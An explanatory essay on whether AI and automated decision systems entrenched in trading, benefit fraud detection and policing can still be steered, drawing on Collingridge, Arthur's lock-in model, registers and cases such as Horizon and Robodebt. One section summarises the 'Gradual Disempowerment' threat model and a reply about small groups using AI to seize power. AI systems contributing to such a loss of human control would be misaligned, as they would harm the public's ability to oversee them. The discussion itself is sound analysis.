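# Can societies steer AI systems already built into critical decisions?

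## How AI takes part in critical decisions

Critical decision infrastructure is the set of systems that institutions routinely use to make decisions many people or markets depend on. Trading firms, stock exchanges, benefit agencies and police forces all run such systems. *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes "Nobody notices infrastructure until it fails" as a common saying in the public sector. Its examples of failure include the algorithm that estimated British pupils' grades when the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which generated false debts.

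Both were automated decision systems, meaning software that makes a decision about a person or supplies a score or recommendation used to make one, whether by fixed rules or machine learning. Steering such a system means deliberately changing what it does while it is in use, limiting where an institution uses it, or withdrawing it. Steering gets harder as a system becomes entrenched, which means that institutions, staff, contracts and other systems have come to depend on it and that changing or removing it has become costly. An institution can still remove an entrenched system if somebody will pay for it, and software can run for decades without becoming entrenched if it is cheap to replace.

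### Rules, scores, language models and agents

"AI" refers to very different kinds of software, and the differences affect who can inspect or change it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by what each allows officials, auditors and citizens to do.

Hand-coded systems, in which programmers write the rules, are the oldest type. Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, which apply the eligibility rules for public benefits, are examples. An expert can trace a result to the rule that produced it, although thousands of intersecting rules may be too many for anyone to keep in mind. Mistakes occur when policy is coded badly or when a rule is applied in circumstances its writers did not foresee. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous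 unemployment, which also excludes women on maternity leave. Scholars disagree about whether such software counts as AI, but it makes the same kinds of decisions as systems that do.

In a statistical scoring model, developers derive the rule from past records instead of writing it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. This formula gives each recorded fact a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An auditor can read the weights, but the deep neural networks behind face recognition involve too many interdependent calculations for even an expert to follow, so auditors have to feed in test cases and study the results. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore put inspectable and uninspectable models in separate classes. Both kinds can reproduce the inequalities in their training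 records.

A company trains a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, on a wide range of text, and its customers adapt the model to particular jobs, often just by giving it written instructions. An agency can therefore adopt one without AI engineers of its own, but it gives up much of its ability to control and check the model. New York City offered business owners a chatbot of this kind, MyCity, which wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

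An AI agent carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Most agents consist of a language model with access to other software. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, once a hand-coded chatbot, so that it can query government data on a citizen's behalf. An official can check a scoring model's result before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted by the time anyone checks. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that overseers must be able to monitor and interrupt an agent while it runs.

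Evidence about one kind of AI system does not necessarily apply to another, and researchers often forget this. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 31% opened with one kind of system but studied another, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support.

### Three decisions from data to consequence

Suppose a pension fund's manager uses a model, built by the manager's own staff or a vendor, to decide when to sell shares. The model uses prices from the exchange to forecast that one company's shares will fall, and the manager's system issues an order to sell. A broker's execution algorithm divides the order into small pieces, because selling everything at once could push the price down, and the broker's risk software checks each piece against preset limits on size and price. The exchange's computers then match each piece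 with a buyer. The sale moves the price a little, and other firms' algorithms react to the new price.

The fund's pensioners gain or lose by this, and so do holders of the same share who have no connection to the fund. The manager can retrain the model or switch it off. The broker controls the execution algorithm and the limits, the exchange sets the terms for trading there, and a regulator can impose rules on all of them. Yet none of them designed the combined behaviour of all the algorithms in the market. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank is working with authorities abroad to understand how AI agents might alter that behaviour, and is testing for herding, in which many traders move the same way at once.

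A benefit-fraud flag may start with a claimant's statement of last month's earnings, which the agency compares with what the employer told the tax office. Software written by the agency or a contractor then applies a fixed rule, for instance that the two figures may differ only by a set amount, or a scoring model estimates the likelihood of fraud from many details of the claim. Officials set the threshold above which a case goes to an investigator. The investigator may ask for documents, suspend payment or demand money back. The household has to manage in the meantime, perhaps without knowing that a computer selected its claim.

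Agency managers can change the threshold for flagging a case or decide that a flag should lead to a phone call instead of a suspension. If a contractor holds the code, changing the rule itself may require renegotiating a contract. Legislators can ban the comparison of records altogether. A court can overturn the individual decision or, where the law allows, the method.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Police officers compile the watchlist and decide where to put the camera. A vendor's neural network converts each face into a string of numbers and calculates how closely it resembles each face on the list. If the resemblance exceeds a set threshold, an officer receives an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. After a mistaken match, an innocent person may have to prove who they are in the street. The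 camera also scans everyone else who walks by. The vendor can improve the network, but the police force controls the watchlist, the camera's location and usually the threshold. Legislators, courts and data-protection authorities decide whether the force may scan crowds at all.

### What there is to steer

In each of these decisions, societies can steer four separate things: the model, the threshold or rule that turns its output into action, how the institution uses the system, and whether the system stays in use. In public debate, people tend to treat these as one thing, although different people control them and some are harder to change than others.

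Changing the model means altering a formula's weights, retraining a network or rewriting code. This takes technical skill and access to the system, which the institution may lack if a supplier owns it.

Changing the threshold at which a model flags a case can matter as much as changing the model itself. A hypothetical agency checks 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. At one threshold, its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Investigators receive 800 fraudulent cases and 4,950 honest ones, so about 86% of the people they investigate have done nothing wrong. At a stricter threshold, the same model flags 50% of the fraudulent claims and 1% of the honest ones, so investigators receive 500 and 990. The number of honest people under suspicion falls by four-fifths, but the agency misses 300 more frauds. The same arithmetic applies to face matching, where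 the police are looking for a handful of people among thousands. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of a threshold is the list of actions it may take without asking.

An institution's use of an AI system includes where the system runs, whom it is applied to, and how much weight it has in the decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that American federal agencies had until April 2026 to bring certain "high-impact" uses of AI into line with minimum risk-management practices or stop them. (This label comes from American administrative policy and is separate from the "high-risk" category in EU law.) Around the deadline, several agencies amended their public lists of AI uses. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label, which exempts a system from the rule without changing the system or how it is used.

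FedScoop found that about 9% of the AI uses in the federal government's 2025 inventory had been retired. This is weak evidence against entrenchment because it does not show how many of the retired systems had mattered to anyone's work.

### How far institutions rely on AI

Financial firms use AI widely but still rarely give it broad autonomy. *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (DIGIT, 2026) cites a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey in which 86% of responding British firms used AI, but only 2% of those asked about agents ran broadly autonomous ones. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the University of Cambridge with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others, found similar adoption internationally, with 81% of firms adopting AI at some level. It found that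 58% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, compared with 79% for office tasks such as process automation. One supplier, OpenAI, provided models to 76% of firms. These surveys measure how many firms use AI, not what share of orders or loans depends on it.

The fullest official figures on AI in benefits and policing come from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's uses, just over half of its list, supported service delivery and benefits processing. The Department of Justice listed 170 uses for law enforcement, and the Department of Homeland Security listed 86. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, doubled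 its listed applications that year, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The law-enforcement totals cover every kind of AI used in that work, including face matching.

A listed "use" may be a nationwide system or a small trial, and nearly 60% of those with a known status had not got beyond the pilot stage. The total rose by 69% in a year, partly because of changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its reporting had changed but its actual use had changed little, if at all.

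### What public registers leave out

Governments publish lists of the AI systems they use, often called algorithm registers, so that outsiders can learn which systems affect them. The American list leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. Agencies must describe the testing, monitoring and appeal arrangements for high-impact uses, but Brookings found some of the required information missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation. A use currently counts as high-impact if AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, called that test "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Where a caseworker or police officer makes the final decision, an agency can argue that the software was never the principal basis. Agencies cited the new test among their reasons for downgrading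 32 uses since the year before, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department.

Britain made its algorithmic transparency register compulsory for central departments and their arm's-length bodies in 2025, and the register held 125 records by the following spring. The government's guidance on the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* exempts information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. There are decent reasons for each exemption, but together they cover much of what a person would want to know about a police tool or a private vendor's fraud model. Australian departments have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, but many statements are hard to find or contain little information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

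The Basque government in northern Spain has a small register that combines these gaps. In March 2025, the Spanish magazine La Marea (2025) reported that Spain had no national register and that the Basque Country was taking its first steps towards its own. By November 2026 the Basque catalogue listed 17 systems. El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026) reported that eight of them use technology from Microsoft or OpenAI and that the government documents no audit for any of them. The employment service, Lanbide, profiles jobseekers. The housing department groups applicants for subsidised homes by age, sex and income, with no measures against discrimination. The catalogue omits the systems that the Basque police, the Ertzaintza, use to score risks and analyse video footage.

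Auditors may have examined some of the 17 without the catalogue recording it, so the missing documents do not prove that nobody checked. But the Basque government had set itself a higher standard in its strategy for AI in the public sector. The *Estrategia de Gobierno de la Inteligencia Artificial del Sector Público* repeats the European guideline that the ability to audit a system is key, above all in critical applications. Jobseekers who read the catalogue can at least find out that Lanbide's profiling exists and ask about it, but the catalogue has no entry for police risk scores.

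Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the US federal AI uses that are in operation and have a known developer. An official who wants to change a system built with a contractor may have to ask the company first.

### Where opinion divides

Some argue that systems like these become entrenched before rules arrive, when changing them is no longer practical. Others argue that legislatures, regulators and courts can still change or remove a system that institutions depend on, if they have the powers and are willing to use them. Advocates of ethical design and value alignment would build public values into the systems and rely less on outside correction. Value alignment means making an AI system's objectives and behaviour match what its users or the public want.

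Much of the disagreement is about questions that one can look up or test. Do new laws bind the systems already running, or mainly those that come later? When people challenged harmful benefit systems, did the agencies stop using them, and how long did that take? Can any safeguard act fast enough in an automated market? Do limits on police surveillance hold once officers have come to rely on it? The person at the end of the process, such as an investigator with a file or an officer with two photographs, is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Whether they do, and whether engineers can repair a system already in use when they don't, matters to all three positions.

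## The argument that systems become entrenched before rules arrive

Those who expect rules to come too late usually begin with David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this seldom happens. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

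*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why people learn about a technology's harms so late. A young technology is still changing, and its effects only show once people have deployed it widely and built it into social and economic life. By then, that widespread use has also made the technology hard to change.

Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, the design and use of cars would have been easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. Collingridge thought this interdependence made technologies rigid.

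He also described obstacles that Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. Rivals may compete to improve the dominant technology and stop looking for alternatives. Experts may shield it from criticism, especially when large organisations pay for their advice. A technology is slow and expensive to correct if it needs years of construction, a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. Planners can also bring about the demand they predict. In Collingridge's account of the energy sector, suppliers built extra capacity in case demand grew, consumers used more because supply was plentiful, and the increase seemed to confirm the forecast.

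Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees. People planning electric cars in 1990 could not foresee everything, but they knew far more about the likely consequences than anyone did about cars in 1908. Many automated decision systems resemble the electric car. An agency that starts using computers to check claimants' earnings against tax records already knows what a mistaken demand for repayment does to a poor household, because clerks made such mistakes before, though it may not know how often the new rule will produce them. Ignorance is therefore a weak excuse for late rules on older systems, but a better one for late rules on AI agents, since nobody has had much chance to watch large numbers of them interact.

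### Settled choices and momentum

The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a technical design can settle a public question much as a law does. He held that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, and that equipment, investment and habit then fix the choice in place. His most famous example was a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses wanted them low to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), partly because the law already barred buses from such roads.

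Winner's less famous example of Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago supports the argument better. In the 1880s the factory installed moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. Winner, following the historian Robert Ozanne, explained the purchase as a way to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. The company abandoned the machines after about three years, but by then it had broken the union. The machines had a lasting effect even though they never became entrenched. An agency that switches off its software may likewise find that its experienced caseworkers have left.

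Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electric power, used "momentum" to describe how large systems keep going in the direction they have already taken. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) discuss the idea in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*. Hughes attributed this momentum to businesses, government agencies, professional societies and schools as well as machines. He thought that society shapes a system when it is young, but that the system increasingly shapes society as more people and organisations become attached to it. He believed that it took something on the scale of a war to change such a system's course.

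Hughes's own research complicates the idea that rules come late. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply system and ten frequencies, while Chicago had consolidated its supply into a single, cheaper system. British engineers were no less capable than American ones. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, traced London's fragmented supply to early regulation. From 1882 onwards, Parliament had passed laws that kept electricity within the boundaries of local authorities so that those authorities could regulate it.

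### Arthur's model of lock-in

Lock-in is entrenchment caused by returns that grow as more people adopt an option, so that the option stays dominant even if another would serve better. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen even when every buyer chooses rationally. He set out his model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

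Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because experience leads to better versions.

For a type-S buyer, A is worth aS + s·nA and B is worth bS + s·nB, where aS and bS are what each technology would be worth to the buyer if nobody else had adopted it, nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the value each earlier adopter adds. If A leads by d adopters, the buyer gains (aS − bS) + s·d by choosing A over B. The buyer gives up B for A once d exceeds (bS − aS)/s. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the model, derives this threshold from the table of payoffs.

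Puffert's *Path dependence* adapts figures from Arthur for two competing technologies, A and B. With no earlier adopters, a type-S buyer gets a value of 8 from A and 10 from B, and every ten adopters of a technology add 1 to its value. If A leads by d adopters, this buyer's gain from choosing A over B is −2 + 0.1d, which reaches zero when A leads by 20. A type-R buyer starts with a preference of 2 for A, which disappears when B leads by 20.

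While neither technology leads by more than 20, each type of buyer chooses the technology it prefers, and the lead rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing game. Sooner or later, the lead passes 20. If A is ahead, type-S buyers start choosing A as well, and every later purchase widens the gap. Arthur proved that one technology must eventually take the whole market, but nobody can predict which without knowing the order in which buyers arrive.

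Now suppose a government decides that B is better for the public and offers buyers a subsidy to choose it.

| A's lead | Type S's gain from choosing A | Subsidy type S needs to choose B | Subsidy type R needs to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | none | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | none (indifferent) | 4 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

At a lead of 100, the government needs a subsidy of more than 8 to win over a type-S buyer. But subsidising type S alone only stops the lead from growing, because the type-R buyers, half of all arrivals, keep choosing A. To shrink the lead, the government has to pay both types. Cutting it from 40 to 20 would cost about 61 in total, on average, and cutting it from 100 to 20 would cost about 484. The larger lead is two and a half times the size but costs roughly eight times as much to undo, because the government has to pay more buyers and give each of them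 more. Even at a lead of 20, A is still very likely to win, though it could now lose.

Arthur concluded that timing is "all-important". A government that clearly favours one technology should tilt the market towards it at the outset, when a small push can decide the outcome. Later, a small subsidy achieves nothing, and a large one may drive out the dominant technology even if the government wanted to keep both.

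The history of nuclear power offers some support for this argument. Light-water reactors dominate, although Cowan (1990) considered other designs superior. The US Navy had developed light-water reactors for submarines, and the technology was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market.

### What Arthur left out

In Arthur's deliberately simple model, buyers cannot delay their choice until they see which technology wins, they do not try to guess what later buyers will do, and nobody owns A or B or sets their prices. Puffert describes criticism from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who thought these omissions mattered a great deal.

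Liebowitz and Margolis took up another of Arthur's examples, in which every buyer initially gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves three times as fast. Buyers who consider only today's value all choose A. After ninety adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next buyer, whereas B would have been worth 31 after as many. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that a company that owned B and foresaw this would sell it below cost until it caught up, then recover the money from later customers. On Arthur's figures, the company would have to make up a gap of 6 for the first buyer, shrinking to nothing after twenty buyers, for a total of about 63, which is an ordinary business investment.

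Defenders of Arthur answer that such foresight is scarce when a technology is new. The market may settle on A before anyone has learned how good B could become. This is Collingridge's problem in economic terms. Puffert accepts that companies plan ahead but finds that early accidents still affect who wins.

Arthur's model also omits the cost of switching, and this omission matters more for AI systems already in use. Its buyers choose once and never switch, so the subsidy of 8 is the price of swaying a new buyer, not the cost to an agency of removing A after running it for ten years. Paul David, the economist who made the typewriter keyboard a famous case, added two conditions that help here. The parts of a system have to fit each other, and investments in equipment and training are hard to reverse. Railways, for example, replace track and rolling stock at different times, so each new piece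 has to match the existing gauge, and the gauge stays in use after the original equipment is gone.

Lock-in in Arthur's strict sense also requires a system to improve as more institutions adopt it. This is plausible for a general-purpose language model, because customers bring revenue, feedback and compatible software, and for a vendor's fraud model if the vendor learns from the records of many clients. But one American state's hand-coded benefit rules gain almost nothing when another state automates its own. Such a system can still be very hard to remove, because other parts of the institution have come to depend on it. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market indefinitely if returns level off as adoption grows.

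The model also gives governments only taxes and subsidies to work with. A legislature can ban A.

### How AI systems become entrenched

Herrera (2026) writes in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that AI becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, people need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. Herrera offers this as a concept and does not measure how many systems fit it. But there is evidence of several processes that would bring a system to that point, although some of the best evidence comes from ordinary software.

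Staff who work with an AI system can lose the skill to do the job without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using a neural network to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the centres adopted AI. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. If the AI did cause it, switching the system off would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never adopted it, at least until the doctors had practised again. The skill to maintain a system can disappear too. In 2020, when unemployment claims surged, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, the decades-old programming language behind the state's benefit system.

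Institutions also arrange their data and daily work to suit a system. The US tax service keeps taxpayers' accounts in its Individual Master File, which dates from around 1960. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the service had general plans to replace the file but no firm date. Few people would call the file AI, but it shows how long software can last once an institution's records are in the software's format and its staff have built their procedures around it.

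A supplier's contract can tie an institution to a system it wants to leave. In 2019 an English judge found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had prosecuted branch managers over such shortfalls. It extended its contract with the supplier, Fujitsu, in 2021 and again in 2023, because branches could not trade without Horizon and an attempt to move it to Amazon's computers had failed. Horizon ran on fixed rules. An agency that rents a language model may find it easier to switch if a competitor's model accepts the same instructions, but it would still have to test everything again.

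Other institutions may build on a system's output. Credit scores, which are produced by statistical models, are an example. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages, relied for many years on versions of the FICO score from the mid-2000s or earlier. Lenders, insurers and investors used the same scores to judge and price loans, so no single lender could have switched alone. When the companies' regulator approved two newer models in 2022, it expected the changeover to take several years.

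Budgets are another obstacle. If a finance ministry has already counted the savings from automation, anyone who wants to withdraw the system has to find the money elsewhere. Australia's government, for example, had included Robodebt's expected recoveries in its budget.

Systems also gain political supporters. Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones with software that classifies loud noises as possible gunfire. In 2024 Mayor Brandon Johnson decided to end the contract, but city councillors voted by more than two to one to let the police keep the system. The mayor refused, and the contract lapsed. The councillors' support made withdrawal politically harder, but an elected official was still able to carry it out.

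Competition may be the hardest of these pressures to resist, because it penalises whoever holds back first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines brief price differences between two investments that track the same American share index. Trading programs profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and seven thousandths in 2011. A firm that slowed its programs for safety would have lost the profit to faster rivals. A rule that slowed every firm at once would avoid this problem, provided one authority could enforce it on all of them.

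No such authority exists between countries. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that rivalry between states makes the dilemma worse. Governments stretch national security to cover supply chains, data and computer chips, and write AI laws partly to gain an advantage. They then learn less from one another's regulation. Shen's argument applies most directly to the development of AI, since a government that stops using an algorithm to score jobseekers gives no advantage to a foreign power.

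Most of these examples involve rule-based or statistical systems that institutions had used for years. The argument is largely a forecast for AI agents. Few of the British financial firms surveyed run broadly autonomous agents, so there is little dependence to measure yet. Arthur's reasoning implies that it is easier to intervene now than later, and Collingridge's implies that regulators also know less now than they would like.

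### When institutions stop needing people

The argument so far assumes that someone in authority wants to change the system but is put off by the cost. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the more radical claim that institutions may lose the incentive to serve people at all.

Their argument starts from institutions' dependence on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Because people can strike, emigrate, stop buying or refuse orders, institutions have reason to keep them reasonably content, even where elections and laws are weak. If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, they lose some of this leverage. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies and relies on machines for policing has less to fear from angry citizens.

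Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, the state and culture affect one another. Companies that no longer need many people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a public with less political power is then less able to restrain the companies. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future this way.

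Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the paper's online announcement that he doubted things would go this way if developers could make each AI system do what its user intends at little extra cost. People would then have capable AI advisers to warn them that they were losing influence and help them prevent it. He was more worried that a small group might use AI to seize power deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition suggests an answer to his doubt. A loyal adviser may warn a company's owners that automation is weakening everyone's position, but also tell them, correctly, that they will go bankrupt if they alone hold back. This answer is weaker if people can coordinate well, and good advisers might help them do so.

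Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that people will hand over so much to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI systems. AI's abilities have advanced quickly since they wrote, but their argument is about how fast institutions change, which depends on many things besides those abilities.

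The nearest historical parallel is the oil state, whose government can live off oil revenue and has less need to tax its people. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods, in many cases starting before they had oil, and found no such effect in general. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil and has remained one. The later study and Norway's example count against any simple rule that governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. They are less reassuring about AI, because even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers and officials.

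Welfare states already pay pensions and disability benefits to many people whose labour they do not need. They do so because those people vote, courts enforce their entitlements, and workers expect to grow old themselves. Widespread automation would directly remove only the last reason. Kulveit and colleagues would say that votes and court rulings lose their force if the people who carry them out no longer depend on the public, which no existing society has tested. Theirs is a serious argument about where present trends could lead, but a benefit agency that cannot get rid of its software today is poor evidence for it, since such an agency often wants to change and lacks the means.

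### High cost and slow law

Systems that are costly to change can still change. Sovacool and colleagues describe mature systems that operators reorganised, that opponents successfully challenged, or that declined, such as electric streetcars in the United States and coal in Britain. They conclude that resistance to change is neither inevitable nor fully determined by the technology.

Railway gauges, whose history Puffert has studied, show that outcomes can vary widely even when the technology is the same. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but the companies cooperated and standardised quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile. Spain still has its own gauge on much of its network because converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion. Entrenchment made conversion more expensive in both places, but they differed in how much it cost and whether the people who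 had to pay could agree.

A system's survival also doesn't prove that a better one lost out. Arthur called the QWERTY keyboard "manifestly inefficient", and for years it was the standard example of lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for the Dvorak layout came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at between 2% and 6%. Other estimates are nearer 10%. A gain of that size may not justify the expense of retraining every typist, so keeping QWERTY may be sensible. Institutions also sometimes keep an old scoring model because it works.

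Slow regulation does not by itself show that a system is entrenched. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's concept, observes that Western governments usually regulated large technical systems after their initial growth. This supports the claim that rules arrive late, but the governments did regulate. Legislatures can be slow because their members disagree, because companies have lobbied them, or because few voters have noticed a problem. Any of these could explain why the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. To demonstrate entrenchment, one would have to find people who had the authority to remove a system and wanted to, but were held back by everything that depended on it. The Post Office's struggle with Horizon comes close. A delayed law would be evidence of entrenchment only if the parliament delayed it because institutions could no longer manage without the systems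 in question.

People sometimes succeed in removing an entrenched system, as financial regulators did with LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark written into contracts around the world. Puffert's account of British coal wagons suggests one way the obstacles can disappear. For decades the railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons that mostly belonged to the collieries. Replacing the wagons and the facilities built around them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, according to the historian Peter Scott. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and regulations obliged them to carry the wagons at set rates or compensate the owners heavily. Those regulations had made sense in the nineteenth century, when they protected the collieries from the railways. After the Second World War the government nationalised both industries, and the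 old wagons were soon gone.

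## The argument that law can still change or remove them

People who think the law can still change or remove entrenched systems disagree about which it should do. Reformers would keep most systems running under better rules, while advocates of removal think some uses should end no matter how well the software works.

### Collingridge's own remedy

Collingridge's own solution to his dilemma was to make decisions that are easy to correct. As Croy explains, Collingridge meant decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the mistake does little damage and costs little to fix. He considered making such decisions equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control, and to keeping future options open.

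Genus and Stirling find more detailed advice in Collingridge's books. Buyers who cannot tell how much a mistake would cost to fix should prefer systems with low fixed costs, because they would lose less by abandoning them. Many small units leave more choices open than a few large ones, even if the large ones are cheaper to run. Scrutiny should continue as long as a technology is in use. A benefit agency that followed this advice would sign short contracts, keep its own copy of the data and rules, introduce software one district at a time and keep enough caseworkers to work without it.

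Croy mainly objects that all this costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth buying. Suppose an agency is choosing between two benefit systems, each for ten years. The cheaper one is a sealed product. The other costs £300,000 a year more, because the agency checks a sample of decisions every month and employs people who can change the rules. A bad rule would cost households £200,000 a month. With the sealed product, the agency takes 24 months to find and fix the rule and pays the supplier £2 million for the change, so the mistake costs £6.8 million in total. With the other system, the agency finds and fixes the rule in three months for £200,000, so the mistake costs £800,000 in total.

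The correctable system therefore costs £3 million more, but it saves £6 million if the mistake happens, so it is worth buying if the chance of such a mistake is above 50%. If a bad rule would instead cost households £2 million a month, the chance only has to exceed about 7%. Collingridge thought people could judge a system's flexibility without predicting how it would interact with the world. Croy is right that they cannot decide how much to pay for flexibility without such predictions. But an agency that is automating its clerks' work can at least estimate these figures from its own records.

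Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* raises the "barn door" problem, that people who count on being able to reverse a decision may act only after the damage is done. Some damage is also permanent. Refunding a wrongful debt does not restore the home a household lost because of it. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge wanted the affected groups to share power over a technology, each with a veto, but never explained how to decide who counts as affected or how to give weaker groups influence over stronger ones.

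### Slow adoption and the time to respond

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give reformers a reason to think there is time. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process by which organisations adopt those products. They cite electricity as a precedent. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity figures, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around it.

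Their view that institutions are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous rests partly on earlier research. They had helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

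This evidence shows that institutions are slow to take up new methods, but not that they are slow to automate decisions, since predictive scoring had spread widely using the old methods. A simple formula can harm people and become entrenched as easily as a neural network can. Institutions that take decades to adopt a method may also take decades to give it up.

Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument that competition penalises whoever holds back. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers could once compete by neglecting safety because other people suffered the harm. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this has not worked with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. By that reasoning, a false debt notice should be fairly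 easy to regulate because the agency that sent it is known, but it is much harder to tell whose trading algorithm caused a fall in prices.

Their advice for systems in use resembles Collingridge's. They list controls that fall between full automation and having a person approve every decision: audits, live monitoring, automatic stops, strict limits on what a system may access, and designs that let people reverse its actions. They also favour resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong.

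*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restates this position for a time of faster progress. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace set mainly by people and organisations. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies fall in the same quadrant as some of their fiercest critics, because both groups expect the technology to overcome the obstacles. In the opposite quadrant are people who treat today's professions and agencies as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and his colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. They say that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence.

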